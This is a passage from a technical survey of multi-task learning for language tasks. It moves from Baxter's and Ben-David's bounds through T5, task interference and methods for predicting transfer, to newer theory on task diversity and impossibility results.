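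A theorem that compares a learner with the best possible function assumes that the learner finds the lowest training error, which gradient descent on a neural network does not guarantee. Baxter's bounds on the gap between training error and expected loss still apply because they hold for every function in the family. He notes that any training error gradient descent reaches is an upper limit on the lowest one, so it still gives an upper limit on the loss. His analysis leaves out early stopping, where the learner deliberately uses less than its full class, so the real gap may be much smaller than the bound.

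Ben-David and Schuller's proof is more sensitive to imperfect optimization because it relies on the learner choosing the group with the lowest average training error. If the learner misses that minimum by η, the guarantee weakens by η. For a neural network, nobody can compute η because the minimum is unknown.

Comparisons between joint and separate training depend most on the optimizer. A joint network can perform worse because sharing hurts those tasks, or because its training settings suit a single-task network. Bingel and Søgaard reused the single-task settings, so their 50 failures are weaker evidence against joint training than they seem. Some of their 40 gains may likewise reflect easier optimization, which none of these theorems cover.

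### The 2017 claim

Bingel and Søgaard's claim that "theoretical guarantees no longer apply" refers to two theorems. It is right about Ben-David and Borbely's theorem but mostly wrong about Baxter's.

Ben-David and Borbely's theorem doesn't apply to these tasks. It doesn't cover label sets of different sizes, and differences in label shares alone exclude 44 of the 45 task pairs. The theorem also doesn't cover most of what people call multi-task learning.

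Baxter's bound on the average gap still holds for these tasks, and for any others, if each task has its own class of heads, a sentence counts as one example, and the error is an average of bounded losses. None of these conditions requires the tasks to be similar. With datasets of this size, the bound is too loose to be a useful estimate of the actual gap, but this is also true for ten tasks with identical labels.

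Practitioners care most about whether joint training beats separate training. Baxter's theorems don't guarantee this for a given set of tasks, even when the tasks are uniform, so it is misleading to say that the guarantee "no longer" holds for varied ones. The condition for which Baxter is cited, that the tasks share an optimal class, does make the comparison fair. If one class contains the best function for every task, sharing it does not raise the lowest achievable error, and the tighter bound on the generalization gap is then a reason to expect a benefit, though not a proof of one. Language tasks with different label sets can still meet this condition, as the mutual gains of part-of-speech tagging and CCG supertagging suggest, but nobody can tell in advance which tasks do.

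It would be more accurate to say that the theory never guaranteed gains for tasks like these, but that it does guarantee something weaker, which still holds for the mixture of tasks. This supports Bingel and Søgaard's decision to run experiments, but not the stronger conclusion people sometimes draw from their remark, that theory has nothing to offer on varied tasks. The repaired bound still shows which tasks need heads that add most to the bound, which datasets are too small to lower the average, and how quickly the benefit shrinks as tasks have less in common.

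| Assumption | Whose | What language tasks offer | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label list and one loss | Baxter | 2 to 1,285 labels | Nothing from the gap bound if each task has its own class of heads, but large heads reduce the saving |
| A known transformation of the inputs links the tasks | Ben-David and Schuller | Different label shares in 44 of 45 pairs | The per-task guarantee and the provable benefit |
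| Independent examples with a bounded loss | Both | Dependent words, log loss, F scores | Nothing from the gap bound for sentences and error rates; F scores fall outside it |
| One class suits every task | Baxter, for a small error | Unknown before training | The benefit, and a small error on each task |
| Tasks are random draws from an environment | Baxter, for new tasks | Ten chosen datasets | The whole promise about new tasks |
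| Equal sample sizes | Baxter | 1,002 to 39,604 sentences | Some tightness of the gap bound |
| Training finds the lowest error | Ben-David and Schuller | Gradient descent with fixed settings | An unknown part of the per-task guarantee; the gap bound is unaffected |

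## 2018 to 2026: putting every language task into one output format

Since 2018, researchers have tried to remove the mismatch between label sets, first by representing the labels of all tasks as points in one space, then by making every task's output plain text.

### Labels as points in one space

In *Multi-task Learning of Pairwise Sequence Classification Tasks Over Disparate Label Spaces*, Augenstein, Ruder and Søgaard kept the shared layers of an ordinary multi-task network and redesigned the heads. Each of their eight tasks is to label a pair of texts. In five, the label is how positive a text is about a topic, product or feature. In the other three, it is, respectively, whether a tweet favors or opposes a target, whether a news article agrees with a headline, and whether one sentence implies another. Each task has two to five labels, for 26 in total across the eight.

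Each label has its own vector of 100 numbers, the same length as the feature vector that the shared layers compute. The network scores each of the current task's labels by taking the dot product of the two vectors. All 26 label vectors share the same feature space, so labels with similar meanings can end up close together. After training, the positive labels from different tasks clustered together, as did the negative labels and the neutral labels. The labels of the implication task showed no relation to the others.

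| Task | Alone | Joint, separate heads | Joint, label vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| For or against a target | 41.10 | 44.12 | 46.26 |
| Article and headline | 72.72 | 72.75 | 72.71 |
| Implication | 49.25 | 49.39 | 49.94 |
| Sentiment on a topic, 2 labels | 63.92 | 80.74 | 80.52 |
| Sentiment on a topic, 5 labels (error, lower is better) | 0.919 | 0.859 | 0.814 |
| Laptop reviews | 76.74 | 74.94 | 74.94 |
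| Restaurant reviews | 67.47 | 82.25 | 79.90 |
| Sentiment towards a target | 64.01 | 65.73 | 66.42 |

The large gains came from joint training, not from the label vectors. The vectors did better than separate heads on four tasks, equally well on one and worse on three, so the paper's conclusion that they "almost always" helped is overstated.

The theory gives little reason to expect more, because the new layer can represent almost exactly the same functions as separate heads. Both have 100 weights for each label, though the new layer has 26 fewer constants, and no task uses another task's label vectors. The new layer therefore doesn't reduce the number of examples that the bounds require.

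Another component, the label transfer network, does use the common space across tasks. For each text, it averages each of the other heads' label vectors, weighted by the probabilities that head predicts, and uses the results to predict the main task's label. Training this component alongside the main network raised the score on restaurant reviews from 79.90 to 83.71, but lowered the score on two-label topic sentiment from 80.52 to 73.90. Augenstein, Ruder and Søgaard suspected that predictions for other tasks, even closely related ones, are less informative than those from the main task's own head.

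### Every answer becomes a string

A more radical solution is to give up label lists. The Natural Language Decathlon, or decaNLP (2018), phrased ten language tasks as questions with text answers and required one model to handle all ten. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, used a short prefix instead of a question. Their model, T5, takes in text and produces text. In this format, the three example tasks could look like this:

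| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | tag words: The old ferry sank quickly | determiner adjective noun verb adverb |
| CCG types | give types: The old ferry sank quickly | `NP/N N/N N S\NP (S\NP)\(S\NP)` |
| Compression | shorten: The old ferry sank quickly | The ferry sank |

T5 builds every output from the same 32,000 word pieces, and every task uses the same loss, the log loss on each piece of the correct output. The model can therefore give an invalid answer, such as "hamburger" to a question about implication. Raffel and colleagues would count that as an error, but they never saw this happen. The only task that did not fit the format directly was predicting a similarity score between 1 and 5. They rounded the scores to the nearest 0.2 and trained the model to write the number, which turned the task into a choice among 21 strings.

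This repairs Baxter's assumption of one output space and one loss. It also removes the heads. The prefix tells the model which task to do, so a single function from text to text can serve all the tasks. Suppose the learner chooses among N such functions and has m examples from each of n tasks. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then limit the average gap to

√[ ( ln N + ln(1/δ) ) / 2nm ]

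With no task-specific heads, the tasks share every parameter, and Baxter's bound on the examples needed per task changes from k + W/n to W/n. But W now counts the entire model, including the layers that produce the output. The standard T5 model has 220 million parameters, so even with 100 tasks, each task would have to supply enough data to learn 2.2 million of them.

Raffel and colleagues write that multi-task learning in this format "simply corresponds to mixing data sets together". A training program that picks a dataset at random and then an example from it defines one probability distribution over pairs of texts. Under the theory's definition, the whole mixture is a single task, so the ordinary single-task bound applies to it. However, that bound limits only the average error over the mixture.

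The shared format doesn't ensure that one setting of the parameters suits every task. If the model is too small for all the tasks, they compete for its parameters just as they would for a shared feature map. The format doesn't make the tasks F-related either, since a string of part-of-speech names can be a common output in one task and almost never occur in another.

A common format also does not turn a list of datasets into random draws from an environment, but it makes Baxter's guarantee about new tasks much easier to test, because a model without task-specific heads can attempt a task that was missing from its training. Instruction tuning uses this ability by describing each task in ordinary language. FLAN and T0 are early instruction-tuned models. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, cite FLAN and Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of more than 1,600 tasks,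 among the evidence that training on more tasks improves performance on held-out ones.

With 1,600 tasks, Theorem 2's minimum of 64/ε² would allow a margin ε of 0.2. But the theorem also requires about W tasks, far more than 1,600 for a model with millions of parameters.

### What happened to the gains in T5

In T5's standard recipe, the model first learns to fill in missing stretches of words in unlabeled web text (pretraining), then trains on the labeled examples of one task (fine-tuning). Raffel and colleagues compared this recipe with training on all tasks at once, with the unlabeled text as one more task, for the same total number of steps.

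GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tasks, SQuAD tests question answering, and the other columns are translations from English.

| Training | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD | German | French | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, then fine-tuning | 83.28 | 71.36 | 80.88 | 26.98 | 39.82 | 27.65 |
| All tasks jointly | 81.42 | 67.30 | 79.78 | 25.21 | 36.30 | 27.76 |
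| All tasks jointly, then fine-tuning | 83.11 | 71.03 | 80.26 | 27.08 | 39.80 | 28.07 |
| All but the target jointly, then fine-tuning | 81.98 | 71.68 | 79.97 | 26.93 | 39.79 | 27.87 |
| Labeled tasks jointly, then fine-tuning | 79.93 | 65.36 | 77.38 | 26.81 | 40.13 | 28.04 |

Joint training alone scored below the standard recipe in five of the six columns, even though the researchers could choose the model from a different point in training for each task, which favored joint training. Across ten runs of the standard recipe, the standard deviations were at most 0.42 points, so chance doesn't explain losses of 2 to 4 points.

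The proportions of the mixture also mattered. When each example was equally likely to come from any task, the GLUE score fell to 76.13. Raffel and colleagues suggested that the model had memorized the small datasets and not seen enough of the large ones. Sampling in proportion to dataset size, with a cap for the largest datasets, worked better, but the best cap varied from task to task.

Fine-tuning after joint training recovered nearly all the losses. Romanian translation, which had the least data of the translation tasks, scored 0.4 points higher than under the standard recipe. But pretraining on unlabeled text mattered much more than the mixture of tasks. Without pretraining, the GLUE score fell 17 points to 66.22. Collobert and colleagues had found the same in 2011.

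The standard recipe combined GLUE's datasets into one task and did the same for SuperGLUE, so the comparison isn't purely between joint and separate training. Raffel and colleagues noted that combining the datasets slightly lowered performance on some of the individual tasks.

They trained their final models on the mixture and then fine-tuned them on each task. The largest, with 11 billion parameters, beat the previous best results on 18 of 24 tasks, and they named its size as the most important reason.

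### Does the text format itself reduce interference?

T5 differed from earlier networks in size and pretraining as well as in output format. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (Mueller, Andrews and Dredze, 2022) isolated the effect of the format by building two designs from the same pretrained T5 model. One had a shared encoder, the part that processes the input, and a separate head for each task. The other shared the whole model across tasks and wrote its answers as text. Both were trained on each task alone and on all of a benchmark's tasks together, with three random seeds.

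| Benchmark | Design | Alone | Joint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | Separate heads | 77.08 | 76.20 | −0.88 |
| GLUE | Text output | 74.53 | 75.55 | +1.02 |
| decaNLP | Separate heads | 57.32 | 58.96 | +1.64 |
| decaNLP | Text output | 56.13 | 60.45 | +4.32 |

The table averages the scores that the paper lists for each task. For models trained alone, the paper's own averages don't match those scores in three of the four cases, and they make the two designs look more alike than they were. Mueller and colleagues concluded that both formats have similar amounts of negative transfer, and joint training did move the score in the same direction under both designs in 16 of 18 comparisons. But by the table's averages, the text format came out 2 to 3 points ahead. About 70 percent of its lead on decaNLP came from one task, working out what a pronoun refers to.

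The prefix was necessary because a sentence could otherwise have several correct outputs, and the model could only guess the task from the style of the text. The average GLUE score was 69.7 without a prefix, 75.6 with a short fixed prefix, and 73.7 with several descriptive wordings per task, as in T0. Mueller and colleagues suggested that varied wordings may confuse a model trained on only nine tasks, although such wordings helped T0 on tasks it had not seen.

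Sharing the output space also lowered accuracy when several classification tasks reused the same letters as labels, compared with giving each task its own labels. The bounds don't reflect this difference, because both setups use the same family of functions.

Many researchers attribute negative transfer to conflicting gradients. A task's gradient is the direction in which its loss would push the shared parameters, and two tasks conflict if their gradients point in opposite directions. Mueller and colleagues found similar conflict under both designs, and conflict rarely predicted which setups would lose accuracy. *UniFlow-RS* (2026) reports a difference for satellite images, where gradients agreed more with one shared output module than with separate heads (average similarity 0.51 against 0.35, where 1 is full agreement). This was measured only once, at the start of joint training, so it doesn't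 show whether the agreement lasted.

### More tasks, or the right ones

Perhaps T5 had too few tasks. In *Muppet*, Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues (2021) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trained jointly on about 50 datasets, with 4.8 million labeled examples in total. They kept task-specific heads, so the tasks didn't share an output format.

The tasks' losses differed greatly in scale and had to be balanced. A model that guesses evenly among 1,285 CCG types has a log loss of 7.2, while one that guesses evenly between keep and delete has a log loss of 0.69. Dividing each loss by the logarithm of the number of possible outputs makes both of these losses equal to 1. Every training step also included many tasks. Using a separate head for each reading-comprehension and commonsense dataset led to severe overfitting, so the datasets within each of these two groups shared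 a head.

The extra stage helped most where labels were scarce. On RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence implies another, the score of the smaller of two versions of the pretrained model RoBERTa rose from 78.7 to 87.8. Its score on a much larger dataset of paired questions stayed at 91.9. Scores on chunking, which was not among the training tasks, rose from 93.4 to 95.5, but scores on part-of-speech tagging fell from 93.7 to 93.2. The score of BART, another pretrained model, fell from 84.1 to 75.9 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending.

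To find out how many tasks are enough, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained seven versions, six with between 10 and 40 datasets and one with all of them. With few datasets, the extra stage made later results worse. Above roughly 15, performance rose linearly with the number of datasets. But each larger set contained all the smaller ones, so the turning point may depend on which datasets were included first.

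Siboni and Rostami proved that this ambiguity is general. Suppose a model of the results gives each task its own effect and adds the same bonus for each task present. Raising all the task effects by some amount and lowering the bonus by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged, because each task adds exactly one to the task count. So no experiment can distinguish a benefit of having more tasks from the average task being helpful, and neither justifies adding every task.

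Siboni and Rostami cite ExT5, a version of T5 trained on more than 100 tasks, for the findings both that more tasks often help and that tasks often hurt one another.

For their own experiments, they used 110 research papers on motor control to generate eight types of training task, including definitions, questions that require combining several facts, and critiques of a study's methods. They fine-tuned language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on mixtures of 6,000 examples each, and tested each model on a type missing from its mixture. On the two main models, which types a mixture contained explained about three quarters of the variation in accuracy on a given target type. A linear effect of the number of types explained 11 percent on one model and almost none on the other.

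Training on some types lowered accuracy on others. A 32-billion-parameter model answered 20 percent of the combined-facts questions correctly before this training. Training it on all seven other types raised this only to 22 percent, but leaving out the critiques and two kinds of multiple-choice question raised it to 34 percent. The harm could also go in only one direction. Definitions raised accuracy on combined-facts questions by 5.3 points compared with an average type, but adding combined-facts questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points.

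No symmetric definition of relatedness can express that task A helps task B while B hurts A. F-relatedness is symmetric, and so is the distance between weights that Evgeniou and colleagues used. Baxter's theorem for new tasks still holds, since it covers an average over the environment rather than any particular pair of tasks.

However, the total number of examples was fixed, so adding a type to a mixture left fewer examples of the others. The experiments therefore can't fully separate the effect of a harmful task from the effect of having fewer useful examples.

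### Interference in the training of current models

Interference still occurs in large models with a common text format. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on four information-extraction tasks using adapters, small sets of extra parameters that are trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. One adapter for all four tasks did somewhat worse than a separate adapter for each, though it needed one call to the model instead of four.

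Much recent work separates tasks that interfere with each other. The method in *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) divides an adapter into parts for different basic abilities. Across 15 tasks, it scored an average of 2.68 points higher than the previous best method on a measure of word overlap with reference answers. *The Parts Are Greater Than the Sum* (2026) reports that automatically grouping and ordering tasks greatly reduced interference on some of them but didn't eliminate it on all. For models that process images and text, *MINT* (2025) groups tasks by how the two kinds of input interact, and reports better results than training on single tasks or on all of them together. All of these methods share less across tasks to get a better fit, as the private layers in earlier networks did.

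Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and earns a reward for those that a program verifies as correct, gave a more favorable result. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use together, and also trained a separate specialist for each domain. The joint model beat the relevant specialist on six of nine tests. On a mathematics competition, for example, it scored 81.2 and the mathematics specialist scored 77.7. It lost by about 2 points on both coding tests and very slightly on one science test. The joint model trained for 1,000 steps in total and each specialist for 400, so it had on average half as much practice in each domain.

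Not every study agrees. Siboni and Rostami cite three other papers from 2026 that found interference between domains in reinforcement learning.

### What predicts a gain

Training on every combination of tasks takes too much compute, so researchers have kept looking for less compute-intensive ways to predict which combinations will help. Bingel and Søgaard used learning curves for this in 2017. In 2020, Vu and colleagues represented each of 33 language tasks as a vector and used the vectors to predict which tasks would help which others.

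Li, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning Using Pointwise V-Usable Information*, grouped tasks by difficulty. They fine-tuned a model twice on each task, once normally and once with the inputs left blank, and calculated for each example

usable information = log₂( probability of the correct label with the input / probability without it )

If the model gives the correct label "delete" a probability of 0.1 without the sentence and 0.8 with it, the sentence supplies 3 bits of information. A low value means the example is hard for this model. Li and colleagues treated two tasks as similar if a statistical test found no clear difference between the values for their examples, and trained such tasks together.

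On nine general and biomedical datasets, training on similar pairs together matched or beat training on each dataset separately, within the margin of error. The F score on CB, a small dataset about what a writer is committed to, rose from 0.650 to 0.907 when CB was paired with a dataset of similar difficulty, but only to 0.664 when paired with one of different difficulty. The score on RTE rose from 0.828 to 0.841 with a similar dataset and fell to 0.714 with a dissimilar one.

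These results don't show that difficulty was the cause. All eight dissimilar pairs in this group combined a general dataset with a biomedical one, while most of the similar pairs stayed within one field, so a difference in subject could explain the contrast. The statistical test is also more likely to rate a pair as similar when a dataset is small, because differences are harder to detect with few examples. CB or COPA, both very small, appears in six of the eight similar pairs. Some scores also varied a great deal between runs, and CB's score of 0.650 had a margin of error of 0.192.

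Similarity of subject or wording has predicted transfer less well. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on one dataset at a time and tested it on the others. Training on code raised accuracy on mathematics word problems by 9.4 points, compared with 3.6 for training on pure arithmetic, while training on mathematics lowered accuracy on code by 1.1 points. Training on Amazon reviews cut accuracy on reviews from Flipkart, another online shop, from 63.6 to 40.0 percent, while training on a dataset about toxic language raised it to 83.9 percent.

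Krishna and colleagues traced several of these effects to typical output length and label balance, which people rarely have in mind when they call tasks related. Martínez Alonso and Plank had also found in 2017 that label distribution mattered.

Even within mathematics, similar wording can be a poor guide to which training problems will help. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) reports that training on problems that called for the same method of reasoning as the target problems helped more than training on problems from the same topic, although the same-topic problems were closer in wording. This held for all three amounts of training data, though with only one random seed.

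Overlap inside the model is not a simple guide to which tasks will help each other, either. Baxter's theory favors tasks that can use the same features, but fine-tuning on one task can damage features that another needs. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identified the model components that mattered most for each task and compared 24 pairs of very different tasks. The more components two tasks shared, the more fine-tuning on one tended to hurt the other. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning restored part of the lost performance. These results come from training on tasks one after another, with nothing to protect the earlier task, so they may not apply to joint training, which keeps using examples from both tasks.

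Gradient similarity may predict the benefit of joint training when tasks share training examples. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between the two on molecular data, but argues that gradients indicate how tasks relate only if enough examples, roughly 30 percent, are labeled for both tasks. Most collections of language datasets have little or no such overlap.

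The most successful recent predictor measures transfer directly. Siboni and Rostami estimated the effect of each task type on each target from a set of short fine-tuning runs, then predicted the results of new mixtures before training on them. Their predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 points when assuming that the mixture makes no difference. On the targets that gained most, choosing task types by their similarity to the target did 3 to 16 points worse than choosing them by measured effect.

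For the 32-billion-parameter model, 24 runs, or about 22 hours on one graphics processor, gave nearly the same benefit as the full set. Mixtures chosen with that model beat an equal mix of all types in 11 of 12 tests on smaller models. But the estimates did not carry over well to a second collection of texts, on cancer research, which had much less data. An automatic rule scores all written answers by comparing them with answers written by another language model, so a type could appear to help by teaching a style of answer.

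## 2020 to 2026: newer theory on diversity, impossibility and tighter bounds

Ben-David and Schuller asked whether two tasks resemble each other. Since 2020, theorists have more often asked whether the training tasks together contain enough information about the features a new task needs. Training tasks can meet this condition even when they are very different, and being nearly identical does not ensure that they meet it.

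### Training tasks that cover every feature

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, assume that all tasks share one true feature map and that each task has its own head on top of it. The learner trains a shared map on n tasks with m examples each, then fixes the map and learns only a head for a new task from m₀ examples.

In a toy example, every input consists of three independent random bits. The true map passes on bits 1 and 2, and each task's head copies or reverses one of them. The learner must choose which two bits to pass on. If all ten training tasks depend on bit 1, a map that passes on bits 1 and 3 fits them as perfectly as the true map does, however much training data there is. If the learner picks that map and a new task copies bit 2, the learner's error on that task is 0.5.

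The condition that rules this out is task diversity. Call the difference between a function's true error and the lowest achievable true error its excess error. The training tasks are diverse with constant ν if every feature map the learner might choose satisfies

excess error on the worst new task ≤ (1/ν) · average excess error on the training tasks

where each task uses the best head for that map. The full definition also allows a small additive term. In the toy case, ν depends on how many of the ten training tasks use each bit:

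| Training tasks that use bit 2 | Average training error if the map misses bit 2 | Error on a new task that needs bit 2 | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | none |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When only one task in ten depends on bit 2, missing that bit adds just 0.05 to the average error across the training tasks, so the learner needs more data to detect the mistake.

If we measure the size of the map and the heads by their parameters and leave out constants and logarithms, the theorem gives

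excess error on the new task ≤ (1/ν) · √( (k + W/n) / m ) + √( k / m₀ )

The proof first bounds the average excess error on the n training tasks by the square root of (k + W/n)/m. It then uses diversity to bound the new task's excess error by dividing this bound by ν. Finally, learning the new head adds the last term. Because ν is outside the square root, the number of examples each training task needs grows as 1/ν², so lowering ν from 0.5 to 0.1 requires 25 times as many.

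The expression k + W/n comes from Baxter, but his theorem for new tasks also required about W tasks. Here n can stay fixed, and the first term still vanishes as m grows. That isn't possible if we assume only that the tasks are drawn at random from an environment. If one task in 100 depends on bit 2 and the learner draws 100 tasks, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them uses bit 2, and more examples of the drawn tasks can't make up for that.

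Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, make the same point about random draws and prove a more detailed bound for linear features. With d inputs, k features, linear heads and squared loss, it is, up to constants,

excess error on the new task ≤ σ² · ( k·d·ln(κm) / (c·n·m) + k/m₀ )

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels and κ measures how unevenly the inputs vary in different directions. The product k·d is the number of parameters in the map, W. A learner that trains on the new task alone has an excess error of about σ²·d/m₀. With 1,000 inputs and 10 features, the new task therefore needs on the order of 10 examples instead of 1,000.

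Du and colleagues state diversity as a condition on the heads. If the weight vectors of the n heads are the columns of a matrix, they must cover all k directions about equally, so that the smallest of the matrix's k squared singular values is at least of the order of n/k. For ten tasks and two features, with weight vectors of length 1, the squared singular values are 5 and 5 if five tasks use each feature, but 9 and 1 if nine tasks use one feature and one task uses the other. The theorem also requires at least 2k tasks, which is 20 in the example with 10 features, compared with about 10,000 for Baxter's bound.

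Only the new task needs fewer examples, though. Each training task must have well over d examples, about as many as it would take to learn that task alone. So the theorem helps when there are a few large datasets and one small one, but not when every dataset is small.

The bound requires the training tasks' inputs, or at least those of a constant fraction of the tasks, to vary at least c times as much as the new task's inputs in every direction. If the inputs are word counts, and the training tasks use newspapers while the new task uses tweets, a word like "lol" that newspapers never print makes c equal to 0 and the bound infinite. For features computed by general nonlinear maps, Du and colleagues make the stricter assumption that all tasks have the same input distribution, as Tripuraneni and colleagues do throughout. Bingel and Søgaard's datasets break that assumption because they include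 tweets, news text and scientific papers.

Applying these theorems to language tasks requires knowing how each task's best head weights the true features. Nobody knows this before training, and neither paper estimates ν on real data.

### Heads that differ between tasks

Language tasks with different outputs need different kinds of heads. In *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions*, Xu and Tewari (2021) let the heads of the training tasks and the new task come from different classes. If the training tasks have linear heads and are diverse, the learned features also work for a new task whose head is a deeper network. The bound gets worse by a factor that depends on the size of the deeper head.

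The reverse case is much harder. Xu and Tewari consider heads that output 0 unless the feature vector points in nearly the same direction as the head's weights. Each training task then gives information about only a small region of the feature space. A wrong feature map that differs from the true one only in a region no training task covers will still fit every training task perfectly. The number of separate regions, and therefore the number of tasks needed to cover them, grows exponentially with the number of features. Leaving out constants, that is about 1,000 tasks for 10 features and about 10³⁰ for 100. Xu and Tewari prove similar lower bounds for other common nonlinear functions.

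This suggests a drawback to the private layers that helped in Reimers and Gurevych's experiments. A nonlinear private layer can fit its task even when the shared features are wrong, so the task is a weaker test of those features. Xu and Tewari still assume that all the training tasks draw their heads from a single class, so their theorems do not cover the mixture of head sizes in a typical language collection.

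They also show that one task with many outputs can stand in for many tasks, under mild conditions on the loss. If a head scores each of k labels with a weighted sum of the features, its predictions depend on at most k − 1 directions in the feature space, because adding the same weights to every label's score changes no prediction. In Bingel and Søgaard's network, which has 100 shared dimensions, the four two-label tasks together could use at most four directions, while CCG supertagging, with 1,285 labels, could use all 100. That would fit their finding that auxiliary tasks with high label entropy tended to help. However, 100 is only an upper limit for CCG supertagging, since most CCG types are rare and directions that matter only for rare types will be poorly covered.

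Xu and Tewari wrote that no one had yet shown empirically that diverse tasks beat randomly chosen ones. They tested this in simulations with a single regression task that had several outputs, varying the number of outputs while keeping the total number of training labels at 4,000. With more outputs, the error on a new task was lower and varied less over 100 runs. When the training task had nonlinear heads, pretraining brought no significant gain over learning the new task alone, and with two or three nonlinear layers it tended to hurt performance. Because the data were artificial, these results don't show how much diversity matters for text.

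*Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) extends the diversity condition to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. The model can fail on a new task, whatever features it has learned, if the task's prompts are longer than any in training, because it has never had to use examples beyond that length.

### Tasks that share one best classifier

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, study yes/no tasks that all have the same best classifier, which is much more than sharing a feature map. The tasks differ only in how often each input occurs and how noisy its labels are. One would expect m examples from each of n such tasks to be about as useful as nm examples from a single task.

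How much a source task helps the target task depends on a number ρ, called the transfer exponent. For every function in the hypothesis class,

excess error on the target ≤ C · (excess error on the source)^(1/ρ)

Suppose the best classifier labels points on a line positive when they are above 0, and the target's inputs are spread evenly. A threshold misplaced by 0.1 then has an excess error of about 0.1 on the target. If the source has few inputs near 0, the same threshold might have an excess error of only 0.01 there. This is the case ρ = 2, in which 10,000 source examples are about as useful as 100 target examples. If source and target are swapped, ρ is 1, because the target has plenty of inputs near the threshold. Unlike F-relatedness, this measure can differ between the two directions.

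If the learner knew how useful each task is, it could pool the best ones, and its error would fall with n as well as with m. Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that no learner can guarantee this from the examples alone. Their theorem uses a number β between 0 and 1 that describes how clean the labels are. At β = 1, the labels of every input favor the right answer by a clear margin, and β = 0 places no restriction on them. For any β below 1, if m is less than 2/β − 1 and n is large enough, every learner faces some set of tasks on which its expected excess error on the target is at least a constant times

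min( 1, m₀^(−1/(2−β)) )

where m₀ is again the number of target examples. This is the order of error that the target's own examples would give, so the other n tasks guarantee no improvement. Yet a learner that has the same data and a ranking of the tasks by usefulness can reach any error it likes, given enough tasks.

In a toy version, there is only one input, and its correct label, yes or no, is the same in every task. In 100 good tasks the observed label is always correct, and in a million poor tasks it is correct with a probability of 50.001 percent. The learner gets one example from each task and none from the target, whose labels are always correct. If it takes a majority vote, the good tasks give the correct label a lead of 100 votes, and the poor tasks add 20 on average. But chance typically shifts the poor tasks' lead by about 1,000 votes in either direction, so the majority is wrong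 about 45 percent of the time. No learner can do better than a majority vote if it can't tell which labels come from good tasks. A learner that knew which tasks were good would always be right.

Hanneke and Kpotufe use the same plan in their proof. They construct poor datasets that look as harmless as the good ones, and include enough of them to outweigh the good ones.

Baxter's theorem still holds in the toy case. If every task must use the same function, his bound on the average gap improves with each added task. The wrong function has an excess error of 1 on each good task and 0.00002 on each poor one, so its average excess error is only 0.00012 even though it gets every label wrong on the target task.

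The result depends on noise this close to 50 percent. If the labels in the poor tasks were right 60 percent of the time, the right answer would lead by 200,000 votes, and counting votes would work. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove in general that at β = 1, pooling all the data is nearly optimal for every target at once. Pooling also works if a constant fraction of the examples comes from useful tasks.

The impossibility result has little bearing on ten datasets with thousands of sentences each. At β = 0.5 it covers only tasks with one or two examples. To cover the smallest of Bingel and Søgaard's datasets, which has 1,002 sentences, β would have to be below 0.002. At β = 0 the theorem covers any number of examples per task, m, but the number of poor tasks it requires grows like 2^(15m), a constant times 33,000 for one example per task and a constant times a billion for two. Hanneke and Kpotufe suggest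 that larger samples could give a learner enough information to rank the tasks itself, but they leave this open.

They also construct an example at β = 0 with just two tasks, which have the same best classifier. With 100 target examples and 80,000 source examples, pooling gives an expected excess error of at least 0.25 on the target, while training on the target examples alone gives an error on the order of 0.1. Pooling still works well for the source task. Negative transfer can therefore occur even when tasks share a best classifier, because the larger dataset is noisy where the target task requires precision.

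Among language tasks, part-of-speech tagging on tweets and on newspapers comes close to this setting, since the labels and most of the right answers are the same. Tasks with different label sets don't share a classifier. But a guarantee that holds for every collection of tasks would have to cover Hanneke and Kpotufe's cases too, so it would need extra information about the tasks.

A rough ranking is enough, and people sometimes have one. For example, forum posts are probably a better source than newspapers for tagging tweets. Experiments with pairs of tasks also rank auxiliary tasks for each target, but they require training on every pair. *Measuring and Harnessing Transference in Multi-Task Learning* (Fifty, Amid and colleagues, 2020) measures how much tasks help or hurt each other during joint training, and uses the result to decide which tasks to train together.

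*Gap Minimization for Knowledge Sharing and Transfer* (Wang, Mendez and colleagues, 2023) builds a theory on a similar idea, that a model trained on one task should do well on another if the two are alike. The paper calls the shortfall the performance gap, and proves that a small gap limits the complexity of the learned model and so tightens the bound. Unlike most earlier distances between tasks, the gap uses the labels as well as the inputs. But it assumes all tasks have the same label set, so it can't compare part-of-speech tagging with sentence compression.

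### The size of the shared layer and the alignment of inputs

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, studied when joint training helps the tasks being trained, which theorems about new tasks don't establish. They considered a shared layer with one small head per task, first in linear models and then in networks for text.

In the linear case, each task predicts one number, and the shared layer outputs k features. If k is at least the number of tasks, the layer can hold a separate feature for each task, so the best joint solution equals the separate solutions and no task gains or loses from joint training. If k is too small, the tasks compete for features, as in the two-bit case from Baxter's model. Wu and colleagues conclude that the shared layer should be smaller than the separate models' layers combined.

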